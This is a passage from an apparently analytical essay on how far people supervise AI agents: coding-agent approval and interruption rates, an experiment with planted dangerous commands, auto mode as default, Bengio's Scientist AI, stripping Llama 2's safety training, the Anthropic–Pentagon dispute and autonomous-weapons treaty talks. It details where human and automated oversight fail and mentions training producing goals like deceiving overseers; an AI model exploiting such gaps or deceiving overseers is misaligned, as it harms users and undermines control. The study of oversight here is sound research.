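The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. Anthropic found that the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined.

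People who complete 750 sessions evidently like the product, and they may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic also notes that part of the increase in auto-approve may come from users simply changing the product's default of asking for approval.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, most turns were again very short and a few very long, with a median of about 20 seconds and one turn in a thousand lasting 55 minutes or more. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns.

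The two studies disagree about whether the agent asks for guidance more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code does, and considers its questions an important form of oversight. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Their volunteers were early adopters working on public code, which may explain some of the difference.

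### Whether people stop checking or check differently

Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Another possible explanation is that many have mostly stopped watching, as some drivers do when their car steers itself.

The rise in interruptions seems to support Anthropic's view, but some of it could come from greater use of auto-approve, since users who approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. If experience changed only how often people used each mode, and not how often they interrupted within it, they would have to interrupt 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under auto-approve for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within each mode. They may be watching more closely or giving the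 agent harder tasks. Separate interruption rates for the two modes would help to show which, but Anthropic's study doesn't give them.

Users also interrupt agents for many reasons. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing information or a correction, while 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help. An interruption therefore shows that someone was at the screen, but doesn't show that they had caught a dangerous action.

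In a better test, researchers would plant errors at known points and count how many of those errors people stop in time, both when they approve each action and when they only watch. They should also check whether people catch fewer errors as a session goes on.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the commands they had to approve. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

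The testers had little to lose in a practice environment, so people protecting their own files might do better. But the low stakes don't explain why refusals fell so steeply over a session. That decline fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues described. The experiment is good evidence that approving each action can provide very little oversight. It had no group that only watched the agent, so it can't show whether watching works better.

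Survey evidence is mixed on whether people supervise agents more closely when they approve fewer actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the output and intervened when necessary. If people were replacing approval with closer supervision, developers who gave their agents more independence should have had more safeguards or been stricter about the approval requests they still received. The survey found no sign of either, and these developers also tended to approve more actions without a close look.

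Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, most of whom also answered questions about permissions. Of those, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents during the work, 52% checked the result at the end and 40% let agents run with little monitoring. The answers overlap, so many people evidently switch between these habits. Interviewees said they watched less closely when they trusted the agent or were short of time. One said that, under a three-hour deadline, they let the agent write everything, tested the result and shipped it without reading it.

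People object at some points much more often than at others.

| When a person can object | How often people do |
|---|---|
| Before a single action | They reject 3% of requests (Anthropic) |
| While the agent is working | They interrupt about 5% to 9% of turns (Anthropic) or 4.5% (Baumann and colleagues) |
| Before work starts, when the agent proposes a plan | They reject 39% of plans (Anthropic) |
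| After a turn | They correct the agent, reject its work or report a failure about 46% of the time (Baumann and colleagues) |

Most commands are harmless and a plan contains more to disagree with, so the low rate for single actions doesn't prove that people are careless. But together with the planted commands, it suggests that many users barely read individual requests while still judging plans and results. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in individual developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, almost the same share as among the other developers.

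Checking an agent's results works well when only the result matters, since a programmer can throw away bad code. But checking doesn't undo harm the agent did along the way, such as deleting a database or sending a password to a stranger.

### Who makes which decisions

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined which decisions people made themselves in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and classified each as made by the user or by Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

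This is a small-scale version of the division Drexler expected, in which people hand over tactical decisions and keep strategic ones. The division varied between sessions. In sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about eight in sessions where the user made most of the execution decisions.

An expert's instruction also typically set off more actions than a novice's, about twelve compared with about five. The model rated expertise by how well each user understood the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if the program concerned accounts. Anthropic could verify success, for example through passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise.

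So the people best able to spot a mistake let the agent do more between instructions. This fits Anthropic's view that skilled users supervise without approving each step, since someone who can judge the result has less need to see every command. The same pattern would also appear if experts wrote clearer instructions that left the agent with fewer questions.

The study excludes sessions in which a program starts the agent and nobody is there to give instructions. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity. People probably have the least control in these sessions, so the averages overstate how much people decide across all uses of the agent.

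### What agents can do and what people let them do

Anthropic argues that models could handle more independence than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By contrast, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

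As Anthropic acknowledges, these figures measure different things. METR's figure is how long a person would need to do the task, while a turn's length is how long the agent ran. An agent might do five hours of human work in twenty minutes. People also have good reason to check on a task that has a 50% chance of failing, so part of the gap may be sensible caution.

Anthropic's better evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. This suggests that people were gradually letting existing models do more, though product improvements could also have produced a steady rise. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models probably explain part of the drop in interventions.

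Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have also begun to hand over larger jobs. OpenAI reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. This figure doesn't show how often they make such requests. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a model estimated how long the tasks would take, and the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their queries.

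Companies that build agents for their own staff or customers were much more restrictive, at least in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners and analysed 86 systems in regular use or on trial. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agents took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

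Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and 16 of them had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which prepared requests for insurance approval, always checked the patient's coverage, then the medical need for the treatment, then the risks. It worked through each step by itself but could not change the order. The teams restricted their agents mainly because they could not yet rely on them to behave correctly every time.

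These operators also had little reason to hurry. Two-thirds of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewees said such agents still finished about ten times faster than people. Gwern's argument about delay is therefore weak here, because a short wait for approval matters little when the alternative is a slow human process.

The survey closed in October 2025, before the surge of interest in agents, and drew heavily on conferences and professional networks. The ten-step limit may already be out of date. By August 2026, according to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro was running research agents overnight and reviewing their finished work in the morning. Anthropic chose this example to promote its product, but the example shows that some operators had moved well beyond ten steps.

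### Whether approval goes first where mistakes are cheap

Under the break-even rule, operators should first stop requiring approval for low-stakes, reversible actions. The limits people report fit this rule well. Of the respondents whom Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions, 98% were more willing to grant an agent read-only access to files than to grant other requests, and 82% were more willing to grant requests when the agent ran in an isolated environment. Most said they would never give an agent full control of the computer's system. Interviewees cared whether they could undo an action, and one relied on backups to recover from mistakes.

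Companies set similar limits. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let agents read from live systems but not change them. Others tested an agent's changes in a closed environment before using them. In Anthropic's sample of actions by other companies' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement.

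People's habits fit the rule less well. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed most often gave agents a lot of independence in testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least often in planning (34%) and security work (39%). This order is roughly what the rule predicts, but the kind of work explained only 2.1% of the variation in how much independence people gave, while differences between developers explained 27.6%.

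This doesn't refute the rule, because the kind of work is a poor measure of how much harm an error would do. Testing a hobby game and testing a bank's payment system count as the same activity. Most of the remaining variation has no clear explanation, and some of it may come from developers adjusting to risk in their own ways.

Other results fit the rule less well. For six of seven types of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. Among people who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of the rest. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They had suspected that heavy users both hear about more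 incidents and approve more carelessly.

In Anthropic's sample, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. A mistake in a complex task may do more harm, but the task also has more steps to approve. People seem to respond more to the effort of reviewing, which is immediate and certain, than to possible errors, most of which never happen.

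Careless approval also makes each review worth less. In the earlier example, a reviewer who caught half of the errors was worth paying for if an error cost more than $400. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, like the average tester in Anthropic's experiment, is worth paying for only if an error costs more than about $1,470. For a reviewer who catches 5%, the threshold is $4,000.

### The maker changes the default

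By June 2026, many Claude Code users had loosened the requirement that they approve the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had switched the checks off at some point or told the program not to ask again about a type of system command.

On 14 August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI system reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Users who had already set a different default kept it, and large organisations got more time to review the change.

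With this change, the maker itself turns the tool into an agent, because no person approves the actions that pass the automated check. Letting the agent act without a person's approval will probably become the norm among Claude Code users, but that won't show that most of them would have chosen it. Many people never change a default, and until August that habit kept them approving actions themselves.

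The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If it does nearly as well in ordinary use, many users will be safer than when they clicked through requests themselves. But Anthropic designed the comparison, and it profits when people give its agents more work. It reports that customers using auto mode finish about 25% more pieces of code. A fairer comparison would include people protecting their own projects and people who receive few enough requests to read each one.

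Karnofsky expected evidence to come before independence, and that was fairly accurate here. Anthropic tested the change for months and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But many users had switched off the checks long before that evidence existed.

### Agents in offices

In Anthropic's February study, software development accounted for nearly half of all agent actions, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Programmers can test code and undo changes, which makes it unusually easy to trust an agent and catch its mistakes later. Anthropic warned that trust might grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

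Office use has grown quickly since then. In January 2026 Anthropic launched Cowork, a version of its agent for people who don't program. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classified 1.2 million sessions from May. A third of them involved running a business, such as combining updates into a report or reconciling spreadsheets. Another 16% involved writing and presentations, and less than 9% involved software development.

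OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June. About a fifth of them, roughly a million people, were office workers who weren't developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. Among business customers, OpenAI reports that weekly use in legal departments had grown 108-fold since February, compared with fivefold in engineering, though growth that fast usually means very few people used it at the start.

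These figures show that agents have spread beyond software, but not how much independence office workers give them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers a clue from an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages, buying things and deleting files. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of these.

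Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They let through about 60% of the actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked later, approved most of the actions that "never" would have blocked. A third group left the decisions to an automated reviewer, which let through about 46%.

The people who approved each action were therefore about as good as the automated reviewer, and far better than Anthropic's testers. These approvers read only 18 requests, in plain language, so they had little chance to grow tired or careless. An office worker who gets hundreds of requests a week may perform more like the testers, but nobody seems to have followed such workers long enough to find out.

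In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its apps for individuals and teams, not only in Claude Code. The experiment and usage figures it published to support the change came only from Claude Code.

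## Whether design, contracts or law can keep a tool from being converted

Some people accept that operators tend to convert useful tools, but think that makers and governments can stop them. They can point to the rules that keep two pilots in airliners and radiologists in hospitals. Anthropic could make auto mode the default because it controls the program its customers run, and a maker with that much control could also have made approval harder to switch off.

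How well a limit works depends largely on how hard it is for an operator to get around. An operator can change a setting in seconds, but finding another supplier may take months, and very few organisations could build a leading model of their own.

### A model that only explains and predicts

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build the limit into the model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

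The design has two parts. The first produces theories that might explain the available data and estimates how likely each is to be true. The second uses those theories to answer questions. For example, if the most likely theories disagree about whether a new drug will lower blood pressure, the second part should answer with a probability that reflects the disagreement.

Chatbots also begin as predictors, but they learn to imitate people, who have goals, and further training then rewards them for answers people like. Bengio worries that such training can produce goals nobody chose, including deceiving the people in charge. The Scientist AI he proposes would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and work out separately whether it is true.

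In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. No publicly known version can yet rival the agents companies sell, so the case for it rests on theory and early research.

The obvious objection is that an operator could put a Scientist AI inside Tallinn's main loop. The model would still have no goals, but the loop would supply one, making the whole system an agent.

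Bengio doesn't claim that the design alone can keep a Scientist AI from being turned into an agent. Among other uses, he proposes it as a guard on other systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and block it if the probability is too high. In a 2023 essay on "AI scientists", he also paired the design with a ban on powerful systems that act in the world, unless someone has proved them safe. In his view, then, the design makes the AI a trustworthy adviser, but the law has to stop people from building an agent around it.

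This reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that design alone can keep a tool a tool, since a guard only works while the operator leaves it connected. The design might still make a conversion less dangerous, because the resulting agent would pursue the goal its operator typed in rather than a hidden one from its training. If that goal was badly chosen, the same model could predict that the plan would, for example, remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. But somebody would have to request that prediction, and an operator who wanted to do harm would ignore it.

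Hardware can be harder to change than software. In Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What’s Next?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests that a weapon's onboard computer should have no connection to its firing circuit, so that only a remote operator can fire. An army would then have to rewire each weapon to let it fire on its own. But a jammer that blocks the pilot's signal would also block the order to fire, and jamming is the main reason armies want autonomous drones. Russell's design would therefore hold best where armies don't face jamming, because they would have the least reason to rewire their weapons there.

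Many weapons let the user switch between autonomous and assisted modes, so an operator can lift the limits of assisted mode by changing a setting. The sociologist Lucy Suchman argues that having to disable an autonomous function does not amount to meaningful control.

### What changes when anyone can download the model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. If it publishes them, every user can have a private copy that the company can't take back.

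Owners of a copy can also retrain it. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from Llama 2, a chat model that Meta had published. An owner who wants an agent may not need to retrain the model, since programs such as OpenClaw already supply the loop that runs a model as an agent.

A licence can forbid certain uses, but enforcing it requires the maker to detect violations and be able to act on them. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, described a military chatbot they had built on an early version of Llama. Meta said the use was unauthorised. The chatbot answered questions and was not an agent, but a licence that could not prevent military use would not have prevented the researchers from turning the model into an agent either.

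Publishing the weights also lets each operator decide whether to convert the tool, when previously only the maker could, so it is much more likely that at least one operator will convert it.

Open weights let outside researchers study a model, and they free users from depending on a company that might raise its prices or close. The largest models need expensive computers, which limits who can run them. But a maker who publishes the weights of a Scientist AI, or any other capable adviser, lets each operator decide whether to turn it into an agent.

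### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A maker that keeps its model's weights private can set contractual conditions on how customers use the model. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense has tested how effective such conditions are.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The main facts are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's rules for the defence department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, among other uses. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

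The department could have broken these rules without changing any software. The court describes them as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic can't see what the department asks Claude, and can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. A monitoring program gives each request a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores.

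Instead, the department tried to change the contract. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department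 on reliability, but the department had not accepted. His argument is close to Karnofsky's view that AI should not be given independence before there is evidence to support it.

The department objected to a supplier having any say in the matter. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael added in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

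The department had a point about the phone call, because officers answer to an elected government and few commanders would accept waiting for a company's permission during an attack. The claim that Anthropic could disable Claude was much weaker, since the court found no evidence for it and the government eventually stopped relying on it.

Neither side's documents show that the department was about to let Claude choose targets. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military said humans make the final decisions. The dispute was about who would have the final say if the department ever wanted to change that.

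Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts.

On 27 August the district court in California struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the risk that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down in the middle of an operation.

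On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the government.

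Meanwhile, the department looked for other suppliers, and by June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the move was nearly complete. Even if Anthropic wins in court, its limits will not return, since the district court noted that the department is free to choose its suppliers.

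Anthropic kept its limits although it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. This is unusually good evidence that a maker can resist pressure from a powerful customer. But the Pentagon had several alternatives and needed only about seven months to replace Anthropic. A contract can prevent a conversion if every capable supplier insists on the same terms, or if the operator has no other supplier.

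The case also suggests that powerful buyers will resist limits more strongly when makers can enforce them. Anthropic's limits had no technical enforcement, yet the government treated the possibility of interference as a national security threat. It would presumably have objected even more to a model that Anthropic could switch off.

### What the Pentagon requires of itself

A law can bind all suppliers and operators at once. In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023.

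The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, once before formal development and again before the weapons enter service.

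None of this bans autonomous weapons. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, and "appropriate" can mean different things for different weapons. A commander who decides where and when to send a drone, and what it may attack, might have exercised enough judgement even if the drone then finds its targets alone. Some weapons, such as supervised guns that defend ships against sudden attacks, don't need the senior reviews. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

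A unit that wanted to convert its drones would therefore need approval from senior officials, but the department would only need to change its own policy. Like a company's internal rule, the directive can slow down a careless engineer or an ambitious officer much more easily than a secretary of defence.

Recent plans point towards more autonomy. In September 2026 Hegseth proposed a new top-level command for autonomous warfare (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*), and officials are now working to set it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Weapons could still be reviewed carefully, but the command's leaders would have a strong interest in getting them approved.

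### The treaty that countries have not agreed to negotiate

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has produced a ban on blinding laser weapons. Decisions under it require consensus, so any country can block them.

The UN secretary-general had called for a ban by 2026 on weapons that operate without human oversight. In November 2026, the treaty's members met in Geneva for a review conference. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028, and campaigners counted 98 countries that favoured one or were open to it. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary rules and Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons.

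*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker during the final night. Supporters of a treaty replaced the planned protocol with an "instrument" that might be partly binding. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" this instrument and mentioned prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the mention of prohibitions had been removed and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

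The conference gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to write the text. Governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended this as real progress after more than ten years of talks. Løvold, who wants a treaty, thinks the decision only gives Russia and the United States another chance to block one, and that other countries should now pursue a treaty elsewhere.

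No treaty currently restricts autonomous weapons specifically, so armies' use of them is limited only by the general laws of war. A treaty without Russia and the United States could still bind its members and might make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not cover Russia's attacks on Ukraine.

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI that November, in Shenzhen. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". But Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. "Involved" could also cover anything from approving each target to launching a drone and leaving it unsupervised.

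Any agreement would also be hard to check. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Scientific American that an army could give a weapon the power to choose targets by changing "a couple lines of code", and could remove the code whenever inspectors came. He suggested examining weapons that have been shot down or captured in combat, as Ukrainian investigators did with the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia. Such inspections can reveal a first violation only after it has happened.

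### Why nuclear launch has stayed with people

Governments have been much more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Their statement wasn't a treaty and included no inspections, but it matched what both countries appear to have been doing already.

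The Soviet Union came closest to an exception. Its leaders feared that an American attack would kill them before they could order a response, so in the 1980s Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, later described roughly how it operated:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
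3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the high command.
4. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker received the authority to launch.
5. If they decided to launch, special rockets would fly across the country and transmit the order to the remaining missiles.

Perimeter automated almost everything except the last decision, which was left to officers. According to Yarynich, the Soviet Union considered a version without them but did not adopt it. Scientific American's description is more alarming. It says the system could in theory launch a first strike with no human oversight, and that Russia is widely thought to have revived it. Yarynich's account concerns the Soviet version, and outsiders can't inspect whatever Russia has now.

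Perimeter's designers had the same problem as drone pilots in Ukraine, since an attack could cut the link to the person meant to decide. They moved the decision to people who could survive the attack, much as Ukrainian units use cables to keep a pilot in control.

Several conditions make this limit easy to keep. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. If each independently had a 1% chance of automating its launch decision, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 9%, compared with 99% for 500 operators with the same odds. A mistaken launch could also destroy the country that launched, so under the break-even rule almost any reviewer is worth keeping. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

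A country with missiles on submarines can wait and still retaliate, so it would gain little by removing the human to decide faster. This is true even though land-based missiles take about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which leaves a president only minutes to decide.

| Condition | Nuclear launch | The most capable AI models | Everyday AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can convert the system | Nine governments | A few makers, as long as they keep the weights private | Millions of users and companies |
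| Cost of a serious error | Possibly millions of deaths, including the operator's own people | Disputed, but perhaps catastrophic | Usually lost work, money or private data |
| Gain from removing the person | A few minutes in an emergency | Faster research and more customers | Time saved every working day |

Everyday agents meet none of these conditions. The most capable models come closer, because few organisations can build them and a bad enough failure would harm the maker too. But while the effects of a nuclear explosion are well known, experts disagree about whether an AI system could cause a comparable disaster. A maker that doubts the danger will not take it into account. And unlike governments, which hope never to use their nuclear weapons, makers profit whenever customers use their agents.

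Nuclear launch is good evidence that people can keep a limit for decades when breaking it would bring them little benefit. It is much weaker evidence that they would keep a limit that costs them money every day. The closest parallel in AI may be a narrow rule, such as one that agents must not control nuclear forces or other systems where a single mistake could kill very large numbers of people.

### A proposal not to build the last step

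Mitchell and colleagues propose a broader limit, that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. Under this limit, makers could still sell agents that work through many steps with tools people have chosen for them.

The paper argues that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. Mistakes already compound when an agent takes many steps, and if the agent can write any code, there is no fixed limit on what its mistakes might do. An outsider who hijacks such an agent could use it to steal private information and then use that information to find more victims. The paper accepts that greater autonomy also brings benefits, such as more help for people with disabilities, but considers semi-autonomous systems a better balance of benefits and risks.

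The main objection is that developers who refuse to build such agents can't stop others from doing so. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from seeking unrestricted models, and a company that withdrew its coding agent would probably lose its customers to a rival. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that the limit should therefore be a law that applies to every maker. Such a law would still have to deal with model weights people have already downloaded and makers in countries that don't adopt it.

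The proposed line is also hard to draw. Coding agents already write and run new code in their ordinary work, so whether they count as fully autonomous depends on the constraints around them. A sealed-off computer or a list of forbidden commands might be enough to keep them from counting as fully autonomous. But the operator often controls these constraints, and many Claude Code users have switched off the permission checks. To keep agents on the permitted side of the line, a law would have to bar makers from offering that option, as well as from building a certain kind of model.

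Such a law could still affect what most people do, because many users never change a default and few would write their own agent to avoid a restriction. That would be a good reason to doubt that most operators will turn tools into agents, but less reason to doubt that some will, since a determined operator with a downloaded model could still write the loop that makes it act as an agent.
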